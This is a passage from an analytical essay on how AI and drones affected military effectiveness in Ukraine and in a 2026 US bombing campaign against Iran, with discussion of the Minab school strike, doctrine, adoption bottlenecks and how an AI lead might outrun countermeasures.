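This is better evidence for rapid engineering than for AI. Some Lancets carried smuggled American processors for autonomous targeting, but the strike data don't distinguish them from other Lancets, so we can't calculate how much the processors helped. Ruzic nevertheless concludes that the choices sanctions forced on Russia are "operationally superior" to Western ones. His data don't support so broad a claim. They include no comparable record of Western drones used against the same enemy, and Ukraine, with Western help, was adapting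 at least as quickly.

### Evolution or revolution?

In February 2024 CNAS concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine but had not revolutionised warfare. People still piloted most of them, the drones were not broadly networked, and their small warheads could not match an artillery barrage. Drones contributed more by finding targets for artillery than by carrying out strikes themselves. Neither side had gained a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's commercial technology.

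In August 2026 Mandle similarly argued that drones had not changed strategic outcomes, that countermeasures were reducing their effect, and that they still depended on people. He cited reports that FPV drones accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of destroyed vehicles, usually after a mine or missile had stopped them. But much of his evidence was old. He presented two announcements from December 2024 as signs of a current shift towards countermeasures, and referred to peace talks expected in 2025 as though they were still to come. By June 2026, according to Scharre, drones had replaced artillery as the cause of most Russian casualties, which removes one of the main reasons for calling them a supplement to older weapons.

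Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, says the war in Ukraine has "revolutionized the close fight". Laird (2026), in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, summarises an interview in which O'Hanlon said that mass-produced drones had replaced artillery and that almost nothing could move unobserved along a 600-mile front. He thought drones had this effect because the front was static. When the lines stay put for years, both sides can fill the air above them with drones, but an army free to manoeuvre might attack where the defender has few. He therefore expected a war in Korea, with its old and heavily fortified border, to look more like Ukraine than a war in the Baltic states would.

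A static front makes drones more effective, but drones may also have helped keep the front in Ukraine static. The front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, before FPV drones were common, which supports O'Hanlon. But CNAS also found that drones made it hard to gather troops for an attack without the enemy noticing, and an army that cannot mass its troops will struggle to get the front moving again. Only a war that began with large stocks of drones on both sides and no fixed front would show which effect is stronger.

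O'Hanlon's narrower claim fits the evidence of 2026 best. Mandle's test, whether drones have changed the strategic outcome, is too demanding for a technology that both sides own. Two sides can both become much deadlier and still be evenly matched, as happened with dreadnoughts. A more revealing test is how an army would fare without drones. Drones now cause so many casualties that either army would probably lose ground quickly if it alone gave them up.

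The effects have also been strategic in at least one case. Ukraine, which had almost no navy, sank 13 Russian warships in the first two years of the war with explosive drone boats and antiship missiles, by Scharre's count. The boats were remotely controlled, so this success is also due mainly to cheap drones and not to AI.

### What did Maven do in Iran?

Palantir's Maven Smart System is software that combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence in one display, and officers also use it to plan attacks. It now includes large language models. The Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, reported that the Iran war was the first major war in which the US military had used Anthropic's Claude.

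American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Scharre adds that US aircraft often received new targets in mid-flight, and that AI helped planners keep up by reordering priorities and grouping aircraft and weapons for each attack. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

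That is a very high number for a single day. The opening of the 2003 Iraq war "paled in comparison", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026). David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 Gulf War air campaign, says the coalition attacked about 150 separate targets in the first 24 hours. But much of the increase since then has nothing to do with AI. The stealth aircraft that led the attack on Baghdad in 1991 carried two guided bombs each, while a B-2 bomber can now carry 80.

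Over the whole campaign, the pace was not a record.

| Campaign | Days | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 43 | Roughly 40,000 strikes | About 930 |
| Iraq, 2003 | About 30 | 19,898 aim points | About 660 |
| Iran, 2026 (US only) | 39 | Over 13,000 strikes | About 330 |

The units differ, because one building can contain several aim points and one strike can involve several bombs. The earlier wars also included ground offensives. In 2003, by the US Air Force's count, almost four-fifths of the aim points were in support of ground troops. Excluding those aim points, the average falls to about 140 a day, less than half the American rate over Iran. The 2026 campaign was therefore probably faster than earlier ones at bombing that did not support ground troops, but no published figures show how much of the difference was due to Maven rather than to better weapons, more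 aircraft or years of preparing target lists.

The US Air Force wants to go much faster. Its Dragon initiative, described in Arquilla's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, aims for 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the 39-day campaign would have taken 13 hours. No air force has enough aircraft and bombs to keep that up, so they would become the bottleneck.

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, also worries about the people who approve each attack. He reports about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks and calculates that each would get just under three minutes of consideration. This assumes that one person approves every target in turn. If 50 teams split the work around the clock, each would have more than two hours per target. The average is therefore weak evidence that reviews were rushed. Investigators' reported findings about one strike are better evidence of haste.

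### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian officials first said 168 people had died, and a local prosecutor later gave a total of 156. Teachers had just begun sending pupils home because the war had started, and many parents were still on their way. In a July letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), members of Congress wrote that, if the reports were true, this was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

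The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the Minab school strike. The targeting data were out of date, and US forces apparently believed the school was still part of the base. Arquilla writes that the data came from before the school opened, about a decade earlier. In July three people told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

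The role of AI is in dispute. Officials who spoke to The New York Times attributed the strike to a kind of human error common in wartime, but Newsweek cited officials who blamed excessive reliance on AI as well as old intelligence. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* observes that people have blamed AI for mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven recommended the school as a target, repeated an error from an older list or was not involved.

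Even if AI played no part at Minab, faster targeting makes such errors more likely unless checking speeds up too. Suppose one in every 100 entries on a target list is dangerously out of date and analysts can recheck 200 entries a day. They could catch every bad entry if the air force struck 200 targets a day, but at 1,000 a day, 800 would go unchecked and about eight of those would be wrong. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, as saying that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to produce targets.

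AI could do some of the checking, for example by comparing each old file with recent satellite images and flagging places that had changed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is stronger if software that could search years of imagery was already in use, because rechecking a fixed building would have taken very little effort. The reports describe a failure to act on warnings, which a better model would not necessarily have changed.

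### What did the bombing achieve?

US aircraft had been flying over Iran almost at will for weeks when the bombing stopped on 8 April. During the 39 days of bombing, Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, according to Foreign Affairs. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and killed seven American service members. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which Gulf states export much of their oil.

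On 17 June President Trump signed an initial agreement with Iran. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, making it less useful for weapons, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The uranium clause would have been a gain if Iran had carried it out. But by 27 June the two sides were attacking each other again, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). The 60-day negotiating period ended on 17 August without an extension, and Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* reports that the talks had paid little attention to nuclear issues.

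Trump had expected the Iran war to last four or five weeks. After six months there was still no way out in sight, Price (2026) reported in *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war*, and reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open when the war started, had become one of Washington's main concerns. Iran now wanted to keep military ships out of the strait, according to the Associated Press' *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still shut* (2026).

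Bombing was poorly suited to reopening the strait. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, pointed out that Iran needed only a credible threat to shipping, not a large force. Suppose Iran could launch 1,000 attacks a month on ships, and shipowners would stay away as long as it could launch at least ten. Destroying 90 per cent of that capacity would leave 100 attacks a month, and destroying 98 per cent would leave 20, so the strait would stay closed in either case. Further strikes would bring no political gain until the air force had found nearly every launcher, and the last few are likely to be the best hidden.

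### Rival readings of the Iran war

Officials credit Maven with the campaign's speed and scale. The 1,000 targets in a day support that claim, but they do not show that AI made the campaign more effective than a slower one would have been.

Arquilla reads the war as another failure of *strategic bombing*, the attempt to win by attacking an enemy's homeland instead of its forces at the front. He lists Korea, Vietnam and Iraq as earlier failures. The 78-day bombing of Serbia in 1999 was a partial success. It contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo but did little damage to its hidden troops. In Afghanistan in 2001, air power toppled the Taliban only once it supported friendly fighters on the ground. Air Force generals have told Arquilla they hope AI will solve the problem. He thinks AI cannot solve it and is far more useful in Ukraine's tactical drones, in maintenance and in logistics.

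His history of bombing is persuasive, but it doesn't show how useful AI is. If strategic bombing rarely works, the campaign in Iran would probably have had poor results whether the software was good or bad. He also gives AI too much credit in Ukraine. He says it helped slow the Russian advance to a daily rate below that of the British on the Somme in 1916, but mines, artillery and hundreds of thousands of remotely piloted drones were also slowing the Russians.

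Schmitt is less pessimistic about air power. In his view, the United States failed to follow up the speed and scale of its first attacks, which gave Iran time to recover and adapt. If so, fast targeting created an opportunity that commanders wasted. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues instead that the campaign failed because it prioritised the wrong air war, not because it lacked intensity. On this account, the United States had a detailed plan for destroying targets in Iran but no serious plan for dealing with Iran's drones, missiles and disruption of trade. If the article is right, striking targets faster would have made little difference, whereas Schmitt's view implies that it would have helped.

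Scharre concludes more broadly that cheap technology is eroding the American lead. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the Iranian Shahed drone it shoots down costs $35,000 or less. He estimates that the United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 per cent of its interceptors for THAAD, a system that defends against ballistic missiles. Zakaria writes in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* that drones made up about 71 per cent of the recorded strikes on Gulf states in the first week of the war.

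The price comparison is a little misleading, because a defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. Spending $4 million to save a $300 million radar plane is sensible. The depleted stocks are the more serious problem, since Scharre expects replacing them to take years. Cheaper interceptors could ease the shortage. Scharre cites one called Merops, which at about $15,000 would cost less than half as much as a $35,000 Shahed. But the United States has been slow to buy cheap weapons in large numbers.

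Missiles, an older technology, also caused the most striking American losses that Scharre cites. Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 radar plane, of which the United States now has only 15, and hit five refuelling aircraft. He is right that a much weaker country could do serious damage to American forces. But Iran did it without AI comparable to the American systems, so the war supports his point about cheap weapons much more than his prediction that AI will spread to everyone.

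### Which links did the wars test?

Ukraine is a better test than Iran of whether AI capability improves military effectiveness, because both sides adapt, similar drones fly with and without AI guidance, and observers can count hits. The evidence suggests that AI brings a large but clearly limited gain at one step of the attack. It is weak evidence of how AI affects the outcome of the war, because both armies are adopting AI and because soldiers, shells and foreign aid also limit what each can do.

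The war in Iran is mainly a test of whether battlefield success brings political results. American forces could strike almost anything they could find, but for at least six months this did not produce a settlement or open the Strait of Hormuz. Faster targeting is therefore not evidence of a better political outcome.

Neither war tested the strongest AI of late 2026. Cheap drones carry small image-recognition programs that can run on inexpensive chips, not general-purpose models. The models inside Maven were more capable, but the main bombing campaign ended in April. If the length of tasks AI can complete has kept doubling every 129 days, the best models of early December can handle tasks about 3.6 times as long as in April. The published accounts describe AI sorting intelligence and arranging strikes. They give no sign that anyone used it to question the war plan, for example by asking how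 the United States would keep the strait open if the Iranian government survived.

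## How far do doctrine and organisation limit the gains?

Doctrine and organisation will probably delay much of the military gain from AI by years, and armies that reorganise well should gain far more than those that only buy the software. Few of these obstacles set a permanent limit, because an army can remove most of them once it has a strong enough reason.

The fall of France in 1940 is the standard example of what doctrine can do. France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and the best French tanks had thicker armour and bigger guns. But the French army spread many of its tanks among the infantry and expected senior headquarters to control each battle closely. Germany massed its tanks in armoured divisions, gave nearly all of them radios, and let commanders at the front exploit an opening without waiting for orders. France asked for an armistice in under six weeks. Historians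 still argue about how much of the defeat was due to doctrine, since the German plan was a gamble, the radios were themselves a technology, and nobody can rerun the campaign with a different French doctrine.

### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle came close to doing that for a battle in the 1991 Gulf War. On 26 February an American cavalry regiment, advancing through a sandstorm, ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

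The coalition forces had much better equipment. Their tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat and work through blowing sand, and their aircraft controlled the sky. But the Iraqis also made elementary mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles marked the tanks' positions across a flat desert and did not stop a tank shell. Iraqi observation posts gave no warning of the attack. Many crews were outside their vehicles when it began, and some ran to air-raid shelters because they thought aircraft were bombing them.

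Researchers reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle in a computer simulation, then reran it, varying the combatants' equipment and mistakes. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports the results.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| All (as in the real battle) | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| All | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| All | No warning only | 5 |
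| All | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| All, but the American formation is strung out | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

When the Americans kept all their equipment, correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, because the other still gave the Americans a big enough opening. When the Iraqis corrected both, the Americans lost almost 50 of their 68 vehicles. That is more than they lost when the Iraqis made both mistakes and the Americans had neither thermal sights nor control of the air.

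A thermal sight is useful at long range only if the target is exposed. A tank in a properly dug position stays below ground until its own crew spots a target, so the shooting starts at short range and the sight's advantage disappears. The value of the sights therefore varied widely between simulation runs. They saved about 37 American vehicles when the Iraqis had warning but poor positions, and 14 when the Iraqis had neither warning nor good positions.

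Other scholars, including Daryl Press, disputed Biddle's reading of the war. Press argued that either American skill or American technology would have been enough on its own. He cited a battle at Burqan, where US Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and another at Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fought at short range and still lost badly. Biddle (1997) replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. He also calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi Al Batin scored only four to eleven hits in total at point-blank range, so the battle was a poor test of how skilled defenders would have fared.

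Both replies are convincing, but the second shows a limit of the simulation. The simulated Iraqis who made neither mistake also shot and manoeuvred as well as American troops, so the figure of almost 50 losses describes a battle against a first-rate army with Iraqi equipment, and few armies are that good. The figure also comes from one model of one battle in open desert.

The results fit the conclusion of *Military Power* that better technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. If AI works the same way, it will most help a well-trained army facing a careless one.

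### The cost of reorganising

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that whether an armed force takes up an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change adoption requires. The money required depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational change required depends on how much the armed force has to alter its structure, training and career paths. He called this *adoption-capacity theory*.

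Expensive innovations that are easy to absorb tend to favour rich countries that are already powerful, while those that require deep reorganisation can favour newcomers, because old and successful organisations have more to undo. Horowitz's example of a cheap but disruptive innovation was suicide bombing, which newer militant groups adopted more readily than established groups with settled methods. The aircraft carrier was both expensive and disruptive. Britain built the first ones, but between the world wars its navy saw aircraft largely as support for battleships.

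AI costs most armed forces little because commercial companies have already paid to develop the models. How much an army must reorganise depends on what it wants AI to do. A headquarters that uses a model to summarise reports needs to change very little, but an army that wants a few officers to command thousands of autonomous machines has to change its units, training, promotions and supply system. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that the simple uses will spread quickly and give nobody a lasting lead, while the disruptive ones will spread slowly and give an advantage to whoever manages the reorganisation.

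### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler, who served as a US Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a case study of what holds back AI in the American armed forces. He identified eight bottlenecks and considered how much a major war would ease each one. The middle column of the table adds a rough estimate of how much each would ease with better AI.

| Bottleneck | Would better AI ease it? | Would a major war ease it? |
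|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Largely | Partly |
| Bureaucratic processes | Partly | Yes |
| Testing and evaluation | Partly | Yes, down to a minimum of safety |
| Integration into units | Partly | Only slowly |
| Industrial capacity | Slowly | Partly, after a delay |
| Cultural inertia | Very little | Yes, after early resistance |
| Political obstacles | Very little | Yes, quickly |
| Human oversight | Only if people trust it | Partly |

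Better AI helps most directly with technical problems. A small drone can't carry much computing hardware, and the best object-recognition programs perform about 30 per cent worse on such hardware than in the laboratory. More efficient models would narrow that gap. They would help less with missing data. The US Navy keeps only a tiny share of the data its warships produce, so the rest can't be used to train models.

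AI could do some of the work involved in bureaucracy, testing and integration. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones that cost about $100,000 each. Officials told Steckler that the armed services had insisted on their existing contracts and that a committee of officers had chosen the drones. AI could have drafted the paperwork faster and might have given the committee better technical advice, but the services would still have controlled the money.

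Testing takes time partly because it requires real flights. The navy's Fire Scout, a robotic helicopter, first flew about a year after the contract, but the Pentagon needed another six years to clear it for operations. Simulation could replace some of those flights. Ukraine has instead shortened its testing of new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks by accepting that some will fail at the front.

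Even a finished AI product can go unused. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI software update, unsure about relying on it in combat. A few months of training with the software might have changed the captain's mind, even if a more capable model would not have.

Steckler's best evidence on culture comes from his own career. In Iraq in 2006 the army paired crewed Apache helicopters with drones, and the brigade's commander said mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. But the army kept the programme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its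 commitment to the pairing. Officers in the field knew pairing Apaches with Shadows did not work, but they had no good way to tell their superiors and little to gain by trying.

Better AI would not have removed that problem. Nor does it sway Congress, which for more than a decade has stopped the air force from retiring a large surveillance drone the service no longer wants. Oversight also depends mainly on human choices. American pilots recalled waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, when the rules were stricter.

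Drones are a hard case, as Steckler acknowledges, because they need factories, spare parts, radio frequencies and airspace. Software for planners and analysts avoids many of these difficulties. His evidence also comes largely from interviews and from one country's armed forces, so it is more useful for showing how the obstacles work than for estimating how many years of delay each one adds.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

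Good data and clear human judgement may be the most important complements to AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argued in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes both more valuable because it makes prediction easier.

Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome matters. Suppose a model estimates an 80 per cent chance that a vehicle belongs to the enemy. A commander who thinks hitting a civilian vehicle is nine times as bad as letting an enemy vehicle escape should fire only above 90 per cent, and so should hold fire. If the commander thinks it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 75 per cent and the commander should fire. Improving the model cannot settle which ratio is right. When software produces a thousand such estimates a day instead of ten, the choice of ratio affects many more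 lives.

Jon Lindsay argued in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI succeeds because peaceful economies supply plenty of data, stable rules and broad agreement about goals. Wars are rare, the enemy changes its behaviour, and governments, generals and allies disagree about what they want. Two other researchers had identified eight conditions that favour machine learning, including clear feedback, large sets of examples and a task that does not change quickly. Only one of the eight, a tolerance for error, seemed to him easier to meet in war than in business. He expected military AI to work best where an organisation has already turned a problem into a stable routine, as in logistics, administration and some intelligence work.

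Data and judgement also become better targets. In their earlier Brookings paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay called human judgement a strategic liability as well as a strength. An enemy that cannot defeat an accurate model can still feed it false data or create situations in which its users disagree about what to do.

Part of Lindsay's case is out of date. He treated AI as automated prediction and regarded more general systems as science fiction. One of the eight conditions was that a task should not need long chains of reasoning, but the models of 2026 can work through software tasks that take a skilled person two days. His points about scarce data and disputed goals don't depend on the limits of older models.

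General-purpose AI makes it harder to say where prediction ends and judgement begins. A model that can propose a campaign plan, list its assumptions and compare it with three alternatives is already doing part of what staff officers call judgement. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, addresses this problem in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). He defines strategy as working out how the available means can serve political ends when an opponent reacts and much is uncertain, and points out that this definition does not require a human strategist. He argues that judgement becomes more important as analysis becomes abundant, and asks whether AI can only assist that judgement or might eventually exercise it.

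The answer depends on what judgement includes. AI may well become better than most generals at predicting how an enemy government will react to an attack, although war gives it few chances to learn from its mistakes. But people expect someone they can hold responsible to decide how many casualties an objective is worth. A government could hand such decisions to a machine, but a more capable model would not by itself be a reason to do so. AI could also take over judgement without anyone deciding that it should, if officers under pressure begin to approve whatever the software recommends.

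### Why forecasts run ahead of results

Steckler's bottlenecks explain why new technology arrives late. Herbert Lin, a physicist at Stanford who once worked for the House Armed Services Committee, has tried to explain why people keep expecting it sooner. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) compares what American officials and companies promised with what followed.

In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of a planned missile defence. The United States opened one operational site in 1975 and closed it within months, because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack. In the 1980s the Reagan administration began work on a shield for the whole country. The programme cost tens of billions of dollars and produced no deployed weapon. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory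 panels. As Lindsay recounts, he objected that the software had to work the first time it was used, against weapons and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know in advance.

The rail gun, which fires a projectile with electromagnetic force instead of explosives, did better in tests. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over 15 years and cancelled it in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough power. Hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, do work. Russia has fired them at Ukraine, but Lin writes that Ukraine has intercepted many and that the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. Officials had called all of these weapons revolutionary or transformational.

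Some of the causes Lin identifies are psychological. Under the *planning fallacy*, people estimate how long a project will take by imagining that it goes well, and ignore how long similar projects took. People also demand stronger evidence for conclusions they dislike than for those they like. Lin thinks this double standard helps explain the *fallacy of the last move*, the belief that an enemy will have no answer to a new weapon. In the early 1970s, American officials expected a long lead in missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. The Soviet Union soon built its own, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

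Other causes are organisational. Managers of new weapons programmes compete for money, and being candid about a programme's problems could end it. The services compete with one another, and politicians want jobs in their districts. The American military also values a "can-do" attitude. The army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors that it later cancelled. A RAND study found that the programme's managers had felt they should stay positive instead of dwelling on problems.

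Lin chose his examples because the promises were extravagant, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. He also describes how GPS was underestimated. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for the system because nobody had established that the armed forces needed it. At the start of the Gulf War a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms. American forces now use GPS in almost everything that moves, and worry that they depend on it too much. Lin cites the futurist Roy Amara, who held that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Electricity fits this pattern, since its military benefits came slowly.

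Lin treats AI separately from rail guns and missile defence, which are *artifactual* technologies, physical devices whose performance depends on physics and materials. AI is closer to an *architectural* technology, which reorganises things that already exist. The shipping container, for example, is a steel box that changed the whole business of transport because ships, cranes and lorries could all handle it. Lin notes that the founders of defence start-ups use this distinction to promote their products, and that most real systems combine the two types. He accepts that software can change faster and more radically than hardware, but money, habit and the limits of human understanding still restrict what an organisation can change, especially in a crisis.

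If Lin is right, AI is less likely than a rail gun to fail because of physics and more likely to fail because organisations don't change how they work. A navy could have benefited from a rail gun with a durable barrel without changing anything else, but a port that kept unloading ships by hand would have gained little from shipping containers.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI may shorten these delays because, unlike electricity, it can help with its own adoption. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, makes the optimistic case in a Modern War Institute article. He expects AI that matches human experts to cut the time needed for military innovation from decades to weeks, if laboratories, test ranges, factories and data links can keep up.

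Steckler reports that engineers in Ukraine spend hours getting new AI software to work with hand-built and 3D-printed drones. AI could do much of that work, and it could also help with training. Ukrainian soldiers say that a drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, but the US Army's new course lasts three weeks. An AI tutor and a good simulator could help pilots learn more in that time, and software that does more of the flying could reduce how much they need to learn.

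Exercises might benefit even more from AI. At the US Army's National Training Center, a resident unit plays the enemy in simulated Soviet-designed tanks. According to Biddle, it almost always beat visiting units equipped with the M1A1 tanks that had done so well in Iraq, because it practised constantly and made few mistakes. Most battalions rarely face an opponent that good. AI could give every battalion a skilled simulated opponent each week, though officers would need to remember that it can behave differently from a real enemy.

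AI could also catch simple errors. At 73 Easting, the Iraqi observation posts apparently fell without sending a message, and the local commander did not treat their silence as a warning. Software could flag such a silence automatically. It could also alert an officer that piles of sand won't protect a tank, but soldiers would still have to dig the tank into the ground.

AI would probably help least with proposing new doctrine. A model can draft a manual in an afternoon, but the French army already had proposals. Charles de Gaulle called for a professional armoured force in a 1934 book, and his superiors rejected the idea. The American officers who abandoned their Shadow drones had also worked out what was wrong. Doctrine consists of shared rules, so a proposal becomes doctrine only when thousands of people have learned it, practised it and come to expect it of one another. AI could supply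 evidence for one side of the argument by testing rival ideas in thousands of simulated battles, but senior officers would still have to accept results that might devalue their own experience.

The evidence from 2026 matches this division between tools and reorganisation. NATO bought its version of the Maven system in March 2025 and declared it fully operational in August 2026, about 17 months later. Some 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine. That is fast for an alliance of 32 countries, but having the software in service doesn't show that NATO's headquarters now make better decisions. The gains reported for the US system come from doing an existing job faster. An American official told a journalist that computer vision had raised the number of targets the system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and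 that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000.

New hardware can also be fielded quickly. A small American company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build the LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed drone, and it flew in combat less than a year later. Reorganisation has been slower. Replicator delivered drones without any new doctrine for using them, and in August 2026 Steckler judged that AI had not yet changed how the United States fights. His view fits the Iran war, in which targeting was faster but the bombing campaign was of a familiar kind.

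### Delay or ceiling?

A delay in adopting AI can badly weaken an army even if it doesn't limit the army's eventual gains. Suppose two armies use the same commercial models, but one takes two years longer to put each new model into service. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 129 days, the slower army's models will always be limited to tasks about a fiftieth as long as those its rival's models can handle. Both armies would improve at the same rate, but the slower one might well lose a war because it was behind. Task length is only a rough guide to military value, and the real gap could be much smaller.

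Competition tends to shorten such delays. Some Ukrainian leaders at first resisted racing drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because the drones looked like low-quality technology. The leaders accepted them when the alternative was losing more ground. An army that resists learning tends to be defeated or to copy the one beating it, so in the long run the surviving armies are mostly those that have adapted.

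This pressure is weak in peacetime. The United States has not fought another great power since the Korean War, and its armed forces can keep a bad idea for a decade without losing a battle over it, as the army did with the Shadow. In wartime the pressure can come too late. France had less than six weeks to adapt in 1940. Washington agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, but the first aircraft arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to use them consistently. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, yet it still rushed the B-29 bomber into service, and engine failures destroyed more of the bombers than the enemy did. Steckler concludes that what an army has built and practised with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise once the war begins.

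Human approval is the only limit that could set a hard ceiling, because a given number of officers can consider only so many strikes an hour. A government could raise that ceiling by assigning more officers, or remove it by letting machines decide. Steckler would allow full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile aimed at a city, but would keep a person responsible for decisions that put civilians at risk.

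## Could a lead in AI outrun countermeasures?

A lead in AI could outrun countermeasures if the leader fielded new advantages faster than rivals could copy or counter them. The best Chinese models appear to be roughly five to ten months behind the best American ones, which is probably too short a lead to be decisive at the present pace of military change. That lead would matter far more if AI greatly sped up weapons research and the leader kept its discoveries secret.

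### A simple model

Suppose a country fields a new military advantage every 12 months, and its rival needs nine months to counter each one. The country is then ahead for nine months of each year and level with its rival for the other three. If it instead fields an advantage every three months and each counter still takes nine, it has three uncountered advantages at any moment. The average number of uncountered advantages is the time a counter takes divided by the interval between advantages.

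| New advantage every | Each counter takes | Average number uncountered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 0.75 |
| 3 months | 9 months | 3 |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2.25 months | 0.75 |

Nine months is a realistic figure, judging by the contests over radar in the 1940s and drones in Ukraine.

The lead in the second row lasts, but it doesn't grow. It would grow only if advantages arrived faster and faster or the rival ran short of engineers. If the rival could work on only one counter at a time, after three years the leader would have fielded 12 advantages and the rival would have countered four, leaving eight uncountered.

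The size of each advantage matters as much as the number. If each makes a force 10 per cent more effective, three together make it 33 per cent more effective, which is useful but far from decisive. A tenfold superiority would require 25 such advantages at once, or a new one every 11 days. But if each advantage doubled effectiveness, three would multiply it by eight. A single well-timed advantage can also decide a campaign, as the new radar helped to do in 1943.

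### How a small lead could become a large one

Pruet and colleagues cite two works on how a small initial lead in AI could become decisive, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The argument depends on AI speeding up research, including research on AI itself.

Suppose two countries are six months apart in AI, and research runs ten times as fast once a country's AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level in January and the follower in July. In those six months, the leader develops new sensors, materials and weapon designs that would have taken five years at the old rate. The follower's research then speeds up too, but it is still six months behind, and that gap now equals five years of research at the old rate.

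The lead might also apply to many fields at once. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time, so the first developer to cross one important threshold may be the first to cross many. A rival may also see little of what goes on inside a data centre, so it might not start work on a counter to a new weapon until the leader has used it.

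Some advantages could appear abruptly even if AI improved smoothly. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning depth, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a planner can reliably foresee. Suppose a change to a supply network looks attractive for six steps and turns out to be a trap at the seventh. A staff that can see five or six steps ahead will fall for it, but one that can see seven will not. The side that plans further ahead could set traps that its opponent cannot recognise.

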